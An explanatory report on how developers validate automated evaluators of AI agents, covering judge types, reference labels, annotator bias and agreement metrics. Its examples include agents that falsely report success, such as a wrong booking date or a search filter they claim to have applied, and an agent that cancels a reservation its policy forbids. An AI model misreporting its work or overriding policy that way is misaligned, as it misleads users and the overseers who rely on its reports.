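# Validating and replacing automated evaluators of AI agents: reliability, drift and cost

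## Automated evaluators of AI agents and why they need checking

An AI agent is a system, usually with a language model at its core, that pursues a goal through a series of actions such as clicks, commands or database writes. An automated evaluator is a program that decides whether the agent did what its user asked. Developers use evaluators because agents produce far more runs than people can read. But evaluators also make mistakes, and each mistake affects whatever depends on the verdict, such as a ranking of agents or the training of the next one. Developers therefore also need to check evaluators against verdicts that people have good reason to trust.

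Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for two on Friday 12 June at 7 p.m. The agent mistakenly selects Saturday the 13th, confirms the booking, and tells the user that the table is booked for Friday 12 June at 7 p.m. The restaurant, time and party size are right, and the agent's message gives the user no reason to doubt the date.

The full record of such a run is its trajectory. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that use web browsers, writes it as a sequence $o_1, (r_1, a_1), o_2, \ldots, o_n$. Each $o$ is an observation of the browser (a screenshot and the page's underlying structure), each $a$ is an action, and each $r$ is the agent's stated reason for that action. The outcome is separate from the trajectory. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may announce a booking at the end of the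 transcript, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. For the table, the outcome is an entry dated 13 June. Evaluators differ mainly in how much of the trajectory and the outcome they receive.

### What each kind of evaluator can see

Most evaluators of agents belong to one of four kinds, and each would catch the Saturday booking only under certain conditions.

| Evaluator | What it receives | When it catches the wrong date |
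|---|---|---|
| State check or test suite | Final contents of a database, file or program | Its author put the date among the values to compare |
| Transcript judge | Messages, actions and tool results, as text | The submitted date appears in that text, and the judge compares it with the request |
| Screenshot judge | Images of the screen, often only a sample | One of the images shows the booked date |
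| Inspecting evaluator | Access to the environment itself, often with the trajectory | It opens the reservation before anyone alters it |

A state check is ordinary code that runs after the agent stops. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a collection of test environments for agents that operate desktop software, the harness runs each task's checker commands in a sandbox and awards the fraction that pass, $R = N_{\text{pass}}/N_{\text{total}}$. Coding benchmarks do much the same with a test suite. The great advantage of such a check is that nothing the agent writes to its user can affect the result. Benchmark designers also plan for wrong dates. After the agent starts work on the travel tasks in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a notice moves the conference by a day, and a solution that keeps the old dates fails.

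The drawback is that somebody must specify the right answer for every task in advance, and agents find valid answers that nobody specified. Lù and colleagues describe a question about the national park closest to Maine's largest city. An agent that replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park failed because the rule accepted only the park's name. State checks can also be too lenient. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline task in which the agent should have looked up one reservation and declined to cancel it. The agent earned full marks even though it never opened the right reservation, attributed that reservation's route to a different one, and handed the customer to a human colleague with the wrong booking number.

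A judge is a language model that follows written instructions, and a transcript judge applies them to the text of the run. If the agent booked through a tool call with the argument "2026-06-13", the error appears in the text. If it clicked on a calendar cell, the text may contain little more than the click and the agent's commentary, which mentions Friday. Judges tend to accept that commentary as true. In one run that Lù and colleagues examined, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the statement and passed the run.

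The judge's input also depends on the software that turns the record into text. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, examined a pipeline whose renderer copied the agent's messages but dropped every structured tool call. Of the 60 steps to be judged, 53 reached the judges blank, yet two separately written checking programs reported no problem. The judges' answers did not reveal the fault either. One model received 27 blank steps that human labels mark as correct, and it flagged 22 of them as errors in both of its two attempts. In the restaurant case, such a fault would delete the only line that contains the wrong date.

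Some facts never appear in the transcript. *AGIBenchmark* includes a booking tool that replies that it has passed the request to the operator and that the result is still unconfirmed. It gives the same reply whether or not a ticket exists. Only the list of bookings shows whether there is one, so if the agent never opened that list, even a careful person or model could not judge the result reliably from the transcript.

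Screenshots help a judge when they show what the agent's commentary gets wrong. In the restaurant-booking procedure in *Work2Skill* (2026), the confirmation dialog shows the restaurant, date, time, party size and any special requests, and a reservations page shows the details again afterwards, so a judge that receives either image can read the date. But long runs produce many screenshots, and designers often give the judge only some of them. If the agent in the example ended on the restaurant's home page, the final screenshot would not show the booking details. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple judge on runs by smartphone agents and found that giving it up to 48 sampled screenshots, instead of only the final one, raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model.

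An inspecting evaluator gathers evidence beyond what it is given. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalizes how this differs from an ordinary judge. An ordinary judge computes $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, so its verdict depends only on the run $x$ and the supplied context $C$. An inspecting evaluator works in a loop. It chooses a check $a_t$ based on its current state of knowledge $s_t$, receives a result $o_t$, and updates its knowledge to $s_{t+1}$. When it has finished checking, it issues a verdict $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$. *VeriCUA* (2026), a design for computer-using agents, first draws up a list of requirements from the material at hand and then uses the screen or code to settle those still open. In the restaurant example, it would open the reservation and read "Saturday".

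This seems the strongest of the four on the example, but it needs an environment that remains as the agent left it. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the final state by replaying each recorded run's actions, which is hard to do with a real restaurant. An evaluator that inspects the environment can also miss things. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026), which studied harm done by agents rather than task success, compared a transcript judge with an evaluator that could inspect the environment but not read the transcript. Of 127 confirmed harms, both caught 66, the inspecting evaluator alone caught 33, the transcript judge alone caught 10, and both missed 18. In one case the inspecting evaluator could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. It is less clear whether access to the environment also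 protects an evaluator from bias, because earlier work on such evaluators reported only aggregate accuracy (*Grounded but Not Immune*, 2026).

### Where model judges came from

Model judges were first used to evaluate chat assistants, whose open-ended answers are too varied for simple rules to score. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and other models of the time which of two answers was better, and compared the choices with about 3,000 expert votes and about 3,000 votes from the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That result did much to win acceptance for the method, but the researchers also found faults. When two answers were nearly alike and their order was swapped, GPT-4 kept the same preference in only 65% of cases. It also accepted wrong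 solutions to elementary mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately.

Unlike a chat answer, most of an agent's work does not appear in the text that a judge reads, so Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made the evaluator an agent too in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. They ran three coding agents on 55 software-development tasks with a total of 365 requirements. Three experts judged which requirements each agent had met, then debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Before that discussion, pairs of experts had disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. The agent judge could map a project's files, find the relevant ones and read them. It matched the consensus about 90% of the time in the best cases, compared with about 70% for a plain model judge.

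A further experiment helps explain the gap. On the runs of one coding agent, a judge that could only answer questions about requirements agreed with the experts 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 76% once it had a map of the project, to 82% when it could read files, and to 90% when it could locate the right ones. Adding a memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one mistake led to others. The experiment used small programming projects and models from 2024, so the figures are out of date, but the lesson that evidence matters as much as the model has held up better.

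### What people do with a verdict

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. When researchers compare agents, errors can change the ranking because they seldom affect all agents equally. Lù and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than GPT-4o under one web benchmark's official rules, but human experts who reviewed the same runs put GPT-4o ahead by nine percentage points. Wang and colleagues warn that misjudging even 10–15% of runs can reorder a ranking substantially.

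A company deciding whether to release an agent needs to know how well the agent performs in absolute terms and which kinds of failure the evaluator misses. An evaluator that misses wrong dates will pass a booking agent that gets dates wrong, even if it otherwise ranks agents well.

Developers also use evaluators' verdicts as a reward in training, where leniency does particular harm. They train the agent on the runs that the evaluator passed, or reinforce the behaviour that led to them, so the agent also learns from failures that the evaluator marked as successes. An agent rewarded for the Saturday booking learns that confirming a date matters more than getting it right. None of the judges that Lù and colleagues tested in 2025 had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge passed had failed.

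The remaining use is monitoring a live service, where evaluators have the least information to work with. Customers' requests don't come with a prepared right answer, so a state check has nothing to compare the final state with. The operator usually relies on a transcript judge instead, perhaps with user complaints and occasional human review. Live services also produce runs unlike any the evaluator's designers tested it on.

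### Validity, repeatability and cost

An evaluator's validity (whether it gives the right verdict) is easy to confuse with its repeatability (whether it gives the same verdict when it scores the same run again). A state check that omits the date is repeatable but not valid, because it will wrongly pass the Saturday booking every time.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how sharply evaluators can disagree about the same run. It covers 2,160 runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests under a company's written policy. In one run, a customer asks to cancel a flight reservation that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends pleasantly. The benchmark's state check fails the run because the database does not match its expected contents, while the transcript judge passes it. A third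 evaluator checks only whether the task called for a database write and whether one took place. It marks the cancellation as a write that should not have happened.

Across all runs, the judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the state check only 56.2% of the time. Disagreement alone does not show which of them is wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs by hand without seeing any evaluator's output. The state check matched their labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in an estimated 82% of runs, compared with 58% for the judge. Nearly all of the judge's errors were failed runs that it passed. The judge was a small model, and a much stronger one did better, but the problem could not be detected from the small model's high repeatability. Zheng and colleagues had made the general point in 2023 that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

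Repeatability still matters because if an evaluator's verdicts change from one scoring to the next, a small difference between two agents may be just noise. It is also easier to measure than validity, since it only requires running the evaluator twice, while validity requires a trusted verdict from another source. That may be why repeatability is sometimes used as a substitute for validity.

Cost is the third consideration, and it includes people's time as well as model calls. Zhuge and colleagues spent $30.58 on their agent judge and put the cost of their three experts' 86.5 hours at $1,297.50. A state check costs almost nothing to run, but somebody has to write one for each task. Im's simple rule costs little to run or prepare, because somebody only has to specify whether each task should result in a write. But it catches fewer errors. In the restaurant case, it would miss the wrong date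 because a write was expected and one occurred.

### The life of an evaluator

Designing an evaluator starts with deciding what success means, which is not always obvious. If an agent is asked to book a table for Friday at a restaurant that is full, it has behaved well if it searches properly and reports this, even though it booked nothing. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends scoring process and outcome separately. Anthropic suggests testing the task itself by checking whether two experts working independently would reach the same verdict on it. It also advises letting a judge answer "Unknown" when evidence is missing, so that the judge doesn't have to guess.

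Next comes validation, in which people label a sample of runs and the developers compare the evaluator's verdicts with those labels. The developers then revise the instructions or the code until the remaining errors are tolerable for the intended use. Bugs turn up during validation and long afterwards. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that nobody could reproduce others exactly. After those faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive program, it scored 95%.

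An evaluator that has passed validation can still go out of date, because agents change and new ones fail in new ways or succeed in ways that the rules do not foresee. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues mathematically that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so error rates measured on one agent do not in general carry over to another. For example, validating a judge on an agent that reports its bookings accurately provides little evidence of how well it will assess one that gets the date wrong and reports success. The paper's proposed remedy has not yet been tested with live judges. Operators therefore keep reading a sample of runs and periodically compare the evaluator with people again.

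Developers eventually replace an evaluator, perhaps because a better or cheaper model has appeared. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift when the model behind a judge changes. If an agent's measured success rate rises from 70% to 75% in the week that its developers switch judges, the agent may not have improved.

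## The reference judgment an evaluator is compared with

A reference label is the trusted verdict that developers compare an evaluator's verdict with. It is easy to produce for the Saturday booking, because anyone who opens the reservation can see the wrong date. Most agent tasks are harder to label. Someone has to decide what the user wanted, read dozens of steps or screenshots, and choose "success" or "failure" for a run that may have only partly succeeded. Labeling mistakes are difficult to find later, because an evaluator looks accurate when it makes the same mistakes and wrong when it avoids them.

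### Where the labels come from

The simplest source is one expert. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chat models respond to users who disagree with them, compared an automated judge with one expert's labels for 320 answers. A single expert's slips and personal habits look just like correct labels, so a second expert labelled 100 of the answers without seeing the first expert's labels. The hardest question was which of four categories described what happened to the model's original claim. On that question, the judge and the first expert reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.52 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level). The two experts reached only 0.54 with each other, so most of the difficulty probably lay in the categories.

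Using the majority verdict of several annotators reduces the effect of individual mistakes. For *MM-ToolSandBox*, a benchmark for agents that read images and call software tools, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) had three experts label the same 100 runs and used the majority verdict. On average, two of the experts agreed on 89.3% of runs. This implies that they split two to one on about 16 runs, where one changed vote from the majority would have reversed the reference label. A majority also can't correct a mistake that most annotators share. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) notes that several raters of online comments can agree on a biased assessment.

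Another option is to have someone adjudicate disagreements. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) did this in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a study of AI answers about the news. When two experts disagreed, a senior expert chose the label, or a larger group did if both positions seemed reasonable. Adjudication can correct an oversight, but it also makes the label for a disputed case look as certain as any other. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that another panel of equally qualified experts might have chosen differently.

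For tasks that change data, the reference can be a gold final state, meaning the database contents that a correct run should leave behind. A language model wrote the gold states for *MM-ToolSandBox*. To check the tasks, Ma and colleagues gave a strong agent the expected changes and the list of tools for each one, so that failure would point to a fault in the task. Experts then reviewed the results. Of the 300 tasks that reached this stage, the experts discarded 42 and corrected about 50, most often by adding a missing record to the starting data. A run can also come close to the gold state and still fail. Among runs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for closeness, a judge that examined the whole run failed 48% of those by Claude Opus 4.5 and 52% of those by GPT-5.4, usually for wrong details, missed instructions or unrequested changes.

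Developers can also create runs whose label they know in advance. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) starts with a correct run and damages it in one of nine ways, such as altering an argument, swapping one tool for another, removing a step or cutting the run off halfway. The judge reads both versions and should prefer the original. No annotator has to label anything, and the developer knows exactly where the error is.

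Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, though. One of KC's methods reverses a text value, which would turn the date "2026-06-12" into "21-60-6202". A judge that notices this could still miss a booking made for June 13 instead of June 12. Removing a step doesn't always turn a success into a failure, because the step may have been unnecessary. The original run must also be correct, and KC warns that this needs careful checking on real tool-calling benchmarks. KC's reported results come from text answers in four languages, so they don't show how well judges do on the damaged trajectories.

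### The order of validation

Goldfarb and colleagues began by developing the standard for judging answers. They interviewed senior experts about particular AI answers, asking what the experts noticed and why it mattered. A small group then turned the interviews into written rules with rating scales, and revised the rules against examples until outside experts could apply them consistently.

Next, two experts who had not helped to write the rules labelled the same answers independently. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, discounts chance. Alpha was 0.83 for sorting cited sources into six types. It was 0.69 for spotting state-controlled outlets, with a wide margin of error (0.52 to 0.83) because the sample contained few of them. It was 0.65 for the political lean of an answer, just below the minimum of 0.67 that the researchers had set, and they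 are still revising that part. Researchers have to test agreement between experts before they assess the evaluator, because if two experts with the same instructions often disagree, an evaluator that disagrees with one of them may not have made a mistake.

After that, the researchers stopped changing the rules and labels and revised only the judge. Otherwise, they might have reinterpreted a rule whenever the judge's disagreement with a label seemed defensible. Once the judge stopped improving or matched people about as well as people matched one another, the researchers tested it on answers they hadn't used to revise it. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81 for source type and 0.97 for state control.

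A further experiment shows how much agreement with experts depends on the written standard. The researchers gave two coding agents a brief description of the task and let each write its own rules for rating sources. Agreement with the experts about which sources were bad had a kappa of 0.03 for one agent and 0.30 for the other, compared with 0.79 for the judge that followed the experts' rules. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that a capable model alone cannot recover expert standards. That seems right, but it also means the low figures partly reflect a different definition of "bad", since neither coding agent had seen the experts' labels.

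*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) also measured agreement between people before testing a judge, but it studied agents instead of news answers. The agents used skills, which are reusable written instructions for a kind of work such as editing spreadsheets. The researchers split each skill into separate rules, for example that an agent adding calculated values to a spreadsheet must use Excel formulas. For each rule, a run was labelled "not covered" if the situation never arose, "pass" if the agent followed the rule and "fail" if it didn't. Two people independently labelled 359 pairs of rules and runs and agreed on 343, or 95.5%. The researchers then compared a judge with the human labels on the same pairs, and it matched on 294, or 81.9%. Because people applied the labels consistently, most of the judge's mismatches are probably its own errors.

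Tan and colleagues froze the judge's prompt after this comparison and then applied it to the full collection of runs. It would be safer to freeze the prompt before the comparison. If developers change it in response to the results, the measured agreement describes a version they no longer use, and if they keep revising until agreement on the sample is high, the figure will overstate how well the judge agrees on other runs. All 359 pairs also came from the agent setup with the highest success rate, while the judge labeled runs from five setups. New pairs from all five would have made a stronger test.

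The same issue arises in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. The main developer of its evaluator, the Universal Verifier, revised it through 32 experiments, measuring agreement on one set of 140 labelled runs, so by the end those runs were no longer unseen. The researchers also hired outside annotators to label 106 runs from a different benchmark, which provide a more independent check.

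### Choices that change the agreement figure

Two studies can follow this procedure and still report figures that mean different things, partly because they handle disputed runs differently. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that use software tools avoid unsafe actions on long tasks. Two annotators labelled 216 runs as safe, unsafe or technically failed, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on 210, and the researchers excluded the other six. The judge matched the annotators on 202 of these 210 runs, or 96.19%.

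If a third person had settled the six disputed runs, the judge's agreement would have been between 202/216 (93.5%), if it was wrong about all of them, and 208/216 (96.3%), if it was right about all of them. The range is narrow because the annotators rarely disagreed. The outside annotators for the Universal Verifier disagreed about the outcome of roughly a fifth of their runs, so excluding disputed runs there would leave a range of about 20 percentage points. Disputed runs are also likely to be the hardest, and a judge that does well on clear cases may do much worse on them.

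Merging labels also raises agreement. When Tan and colleagues counted "pass" and "fail" together as "covered", the judge's agreement with people rose from 81.9% to 88.6%. Merging them was reasonable for their main question of how many rules the benchmark tested. But it hides 24 pairs where the judge and the people agreed that a rule applied but disagreed about whether the agent had followed it. The researchers later used the "fail" verdicts to decide which instructions to emphasize in the skills, and 81.9% is the relevant figure for that purpose.

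The effect was far larger in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, where the judge matched the experts' shared label on 44.9% of answers with the four categories described earlier, and on 85.2% after the researchers merged them into two. Researchers can also drop unreliable labels. *BiasTrace* (2026), which labels the written reasoning of language models, excluded two labels whose kappa stayed below 0.3. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, as long as readers know that the average excludes the difficult ones.

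Studies also differ in what they show annotators. Ma and colleagues gave theirs exactly what the judge received, including its instructions, the criteria for completing the task and a list of changes to the database. Any disagreement then comes from how people and the judge interpreted the same evidence. But this approach can't reveal whether the evidence was sufficient. In the case Xia and colleagues described, where faulty software gave judges blank steps, annotators shown the same blank steps would have had no better basis for a verdict. To find that kind of fault, at least some annotators need access to the original run or to the environment. Labeling a small sample both ways would help, because the difference between the two sets of human labels would show how much the judge's limited view affects the verdicts.

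### Process labels and outcome labels

Human labels can also judge either process, meaning whether the agent acted well, or outcome, meaning whether the user got the result. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes an agent that finds the correct product in an online shop but must log in before adding it to the cart. If the agent has no password and reports the obstacle clearly, it earns full marks for process, but the outcome is still a failure because the cart is empty. Two annotators could agree on every fact of this run and give it opposite labels if their instructions didn't say whether to judge process or outcome.

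An outcome label also depends on assumptions about what the user would accept. For example, an agent asked to reserve a table through the booking site Resy might book the right table through its competitor OpenTable. The researchers assume that most users care mainly about the table. They are stricter about unrequested additions, such as a warranty. Other researchers could reasonably decide such cases differently, so the written standard has to include these assumptions.

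Process labels tend to be less consistent than outcome labels. Before the outside annotators saw the Universal Verifier's verdicts, pairs of them agreed on the outcome of 79.6% of runs and on the process of 72.8%. Yet the 97% agreement in *LPS-BENCH* was also about process, since an unsafe step counts against the agent even if the run ends without harm. Agreement was probably higher there partly because Chen and colleagues supplied a separate written criterion for each case, so the annotators had less to interpret. Their two annotators were also project members, and they read text logs from simulated tools, which is probably easier than judging screenshots of real websites.

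### Labelling before and after seeing the evaluator's verdict

Annotators who read an evaluator's reasoning may notice things they had missed, but they may also defer to it. The study of the Universal Verifier tried to measure how annotators' labels changed by collecting them twice. In the blind stage, the outside annotators saw the task, the run and a list of criteria without scores. In the informed stage, they saw the evaluator's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed. Even the blind stage was not entirely independent of the evaluator, which had generated the criteria.

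The informed stage raised kappa between the evaluator and the human outcome labels from 0.39 to 0.63. Individual annotators changed 34 of their outcome verdicts (16.6%). Of these changes, 33 were towards the evaluator's verdict and 31 were from success to failure.

The researchers take this as evidence that the evaluator finds mistakes people overlook, and one annotator's comments support that interpretation. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator first trusted the agent's choice because it had set the right filters, but the results showed a cheaper car. In another task, the annotator had accepted a list of services at a parcel shop because they sounded plausible, then found that no screenshot showed them. Both look like real corrections, and a third person could check them against the screenshots.

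The evaluator may also have swayed the annotators. They read detailed arguments from only one side, and agreeing with a verdict takes less effort than building a case against it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this effect with 410 annotators on subjective text-labelling tasks. People who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them and reported more confidence in their work. Scoring the model against the resulting labels raised its F1 by as much as 0.56 on some labels. The effect may not be the same size for agent runs, where there are more facts to check, but its direction is worrying.

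Agreement between annotators doesn't settle the question. After annotators saw the evaluator's verdicts, pairs of them agreed on 82.5% of outcomes, up from 79.6%, but their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Kappa can fall while raw agreement rises if one label becomes more common, as "failure" did here. A better test would be to have new annotators, who don't know the evaluator's verdicts, examine the changed labels mixed with unchanged ones. Another would be to show some annotators a deliberately wrong verdict and count how many accept it.

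Some of the changes were probably corrections and some deference, in unknown proportions, so the blind kappa of 0.39 likely understates the evaluator's accuracy and the informed kappa of 0.63 likely overstates it. The study's comparison with two rival evaluators used the informed labels, which the annotators had revised after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning but not the rivals'. The finding that the evaluator agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another also depends on the informed labels. The evaluator's kappa, averaged over three runs, was 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. With blind labels, the comparison would be 0.39 against 0.57.

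### When a later expert disagrees with the labels

Later reviewers can also disagree with reference labels. An expert on the Universal Verifier team re-examined 30 runs that annotators had labelled successful in AGENTREWARDBENCH, the web-agent study by Lù and colleagues, and would have failed eight of them (27%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 14% to 44%.

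At least one of the eight looks like a plain mistake. The task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. Others may reflect a different standard. Both teams judged outcomes, but Lù and colleagues recorded side effects separately from success, while the later team fails a run for a serious side effect. An agent that bought the right product but added an unwanted warranty could therefore count as a success with a side effect in the first study and a failure in the later one.

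Ordinary disagreement could also account for much of the result. AGENTREWARDBENCH's annotators agreed 89.3% of the time and labeled 356 of its 1,302 runs as successes. If their disagreements fell evenly in both directions, a second annotator from the same team would have reversed about a fifth of the success labels. The observed eight in 30 is not far above that. The later expert also reviewed only successes, so they could not find runs that the original annotators had wrongly marked as failures. To separate error from a difference in standards, both teams would have to label the same mixture of runs under each other's written rules and give a reason for every failure.

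### Correcting for strict and lenient annotators

Some disagreement between raters is systematic because some people are stricter than others. Researchers in educational testing have long estimated this strictness and adjusted for it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, cites a paper by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) that applies the idea to human labels in AI evaluation. Their approach uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that can estimate the work's quality and the rater's strictness together.

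*VetScore* (2026), which rates how harmful statements in veterinary advice could be, uses a model of this type. With only two labels, pass and fail, it reduces to

$$P_a(\text{pass} \mid \theta_n) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_n - \tau_a)}}$$

where $\theta_n$ is the quality of run $n$ and $\tau_a$ is the strictness of annotator $a$. Take a fairly good run with $\theta_n = 0.5$. A lenient annotator with $\tau_a = -1$ would pass it with a probability of 82%, and a strict one with $\tau_a = 1$ would pass it with a probability of 38%. Given enough overlapping labels, the model can estimate both quantities, so a pass from the strict annotator counts for more. The annotators in *VetScore* did turn out to have substantially different thresholds.

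These applications concern written text. Applying the model to agent runs is harder in practice because the runs take so long to label. A study with two annotators and a hundred runs can show that one annotator passes more runs than the other, but it provides little evidence of how either judges a particular kind of task. The model also can't show which annotator applies the right standard.

It also can't correct an error that everyone makes, since it would attribute the shared verdict to the quality of the run. *JABER* (2026), a method for collecting labels from people and language models together, addresses part of this problem. When people and models agree, it allows for both the label being right and a shared bias, and it updates the balance between the two as new labels arrive. Even so, if every annotator and every model had accepted the message about Friday 12 June, more labels of the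 same kind would only have increased confidence in the wrong answer, and somebody would have had to open the reservation to find the error.

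## Measuring agreement, errors and repeatability

Once runs have trusted labels, each run falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it succeeded and whether the judge passed it. The common measures of agreement are all calculated from the number of runs in each group. Some measures describe only the judge, but others also depend on the share of runs that succeeded, so the same judge can score much better or worse on them when the agent changes.

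### One judge on three sets of runs

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks and succeeds on 60. The judge passes 54 of the 60 successes but also 42 of the 140 failures.

| | Truly succeeded | Truly failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 54 (true positives, TP) | 42 (false positives, FP) | 96 |
| Judge fails | 6 (false negatives, FN) | 98 (true negatives, TN) | 104 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

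Accuracy is the share of all runs that the judge gets right (152/200 = 0.76). Sensitivity is the share of true successes that it passes (54/60 = 0.90), and specificity is the share of true failures that it fails (98/140 = 0.70). Precision is the share of passed runs that truly succeeded (only 54/96 = 0.56). Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity (0.80), and Youden's J is the sum of the two minus one (0.60). Youden's J is zero for a judge that passes everything, fails everything or guesses.

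Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would occur if the judge's verdicts had nothing to do with the labels:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The judge passes 48% of the runs, and 30% actually succeeded. If its verdicts were unrelated to the true outcomes, the two would match on a success in 0.48 × 0.30 = 14.4% of runs and on a failure in 0.52 × 0.70 = 36.4%, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.508. Kappa is (0.76 − 0.508)/(1 − 0.508), or 0.51.

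If the same judge assesses a better agent that succeeds on 150 of 200 tasks, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, the judge passes 135 successes and 15 failures. For a third agent that succeeds on 190 of the 200 tasks, the judge passes 171 successes and 3 failures.

| Measure | Formula | 60 successes | 150 successes | 190 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all runs | 76% | 85% | 89% |
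| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 56% | 90% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | ($p_o$ − $p_e$) / (1 − $p_e$) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Accuracy, precision and kappa all depend on the mix of successes and failures. Kappa rises from 0.51 to 0.60, then drops to 0.34 because almost any lenient judge would agree with the labels when 95% of runs succeed. Accuracy can instead be misleadingly high, since a judge that passes every run would score 95% on the third agent. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Google guidance warning developers that a lenient judge can look accurate on mostly valid items while missing the errors.

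Sensitivity, specificity, balanced accuracy and J describe the judge itself, although they too can change if a new agent succeeds or fails in different ways. The mix of successes and failures also affects how precisely developers can estimate these measures. A specificity of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.77 if the judge correctly identified 98 of 140 failures, but about 0.40 to 0.89 if it correctly identified 7 of 10.

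Precision is still the right measure for some purposes. A developer who trains an agent on the runs that the judge passes needs to know what share of them are failures, which is 44% for the first agent and 10% for the second. The developer has to measure precision on runs with roughly the same success rate as the training runs.

### Choosing a judge to compare agents

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that J is the best single measure for choosing a judge when the goal is to compare models. If a model's true success rate is $x$, the judge will on average report

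$$y = \text{sensitivity} \cdot x + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - x)$$

When the true success rate changes by $\Delta x$, the reported rate changes by $\Delta y = J \cdot \Delta x$. The invented judge reports 48% for the agent with a true rate of 30% and 75% for the agent with a true rate of 75%, so it shrinks a gap of 45 points to 27. A judge with a higher $J$ preserves more of the gap. Developers can also invert the equation to correct a reported success rate. Balanced accuracy equals $(J + 1)/2$, so it ranks judges in the same order as $J$. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy because people find a scale from 0 to 1 easier to read.

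In one example from Collot and colleagues, two judges look for policy violations in 1,000 answers, of which 8.3% contain one. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and correctly clears 85% of the other answers, which gives a J of 0.61. Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%, for a J of 0.49. Judge B has the higher accuracy, at 90% against 85%, but a judge that never reported a violation would score about 92%. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with random error rates. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked five models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

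J measures how much of a true difference between models remains in the reported rates, but not how much those rates vary from one sample of answers to the next. That variation is proportional to $\sqrt{y(1-y)}$, where y is the share of answers a judge flags, so it is larger for Judge A (19.6%) than for Judge B (11.6%). Dividing J by this quantity gives about 1.5 for both. With the same number of answers, the two judges would therefore be about equally good at detecting a small difference between models that break the policy roughly this often. Judge A's higher J matters more when samples are large or when developers care about the size of the difference.

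The argument also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails if, for example, the judge favours models from its own family. Such a judge could have a high J and still rank two agents in the wrong order.

They reject kappa for choosing judges because it measures consistency between two raters, while developers want accuracy against the truth. This argument is convincing when the label is a fact, such as the date in a database. But many reference labels are partly opinions. Kappa is then useful for comparing how well the judge agrees with people and how well people agree with one another, if both are measured on the same runs.

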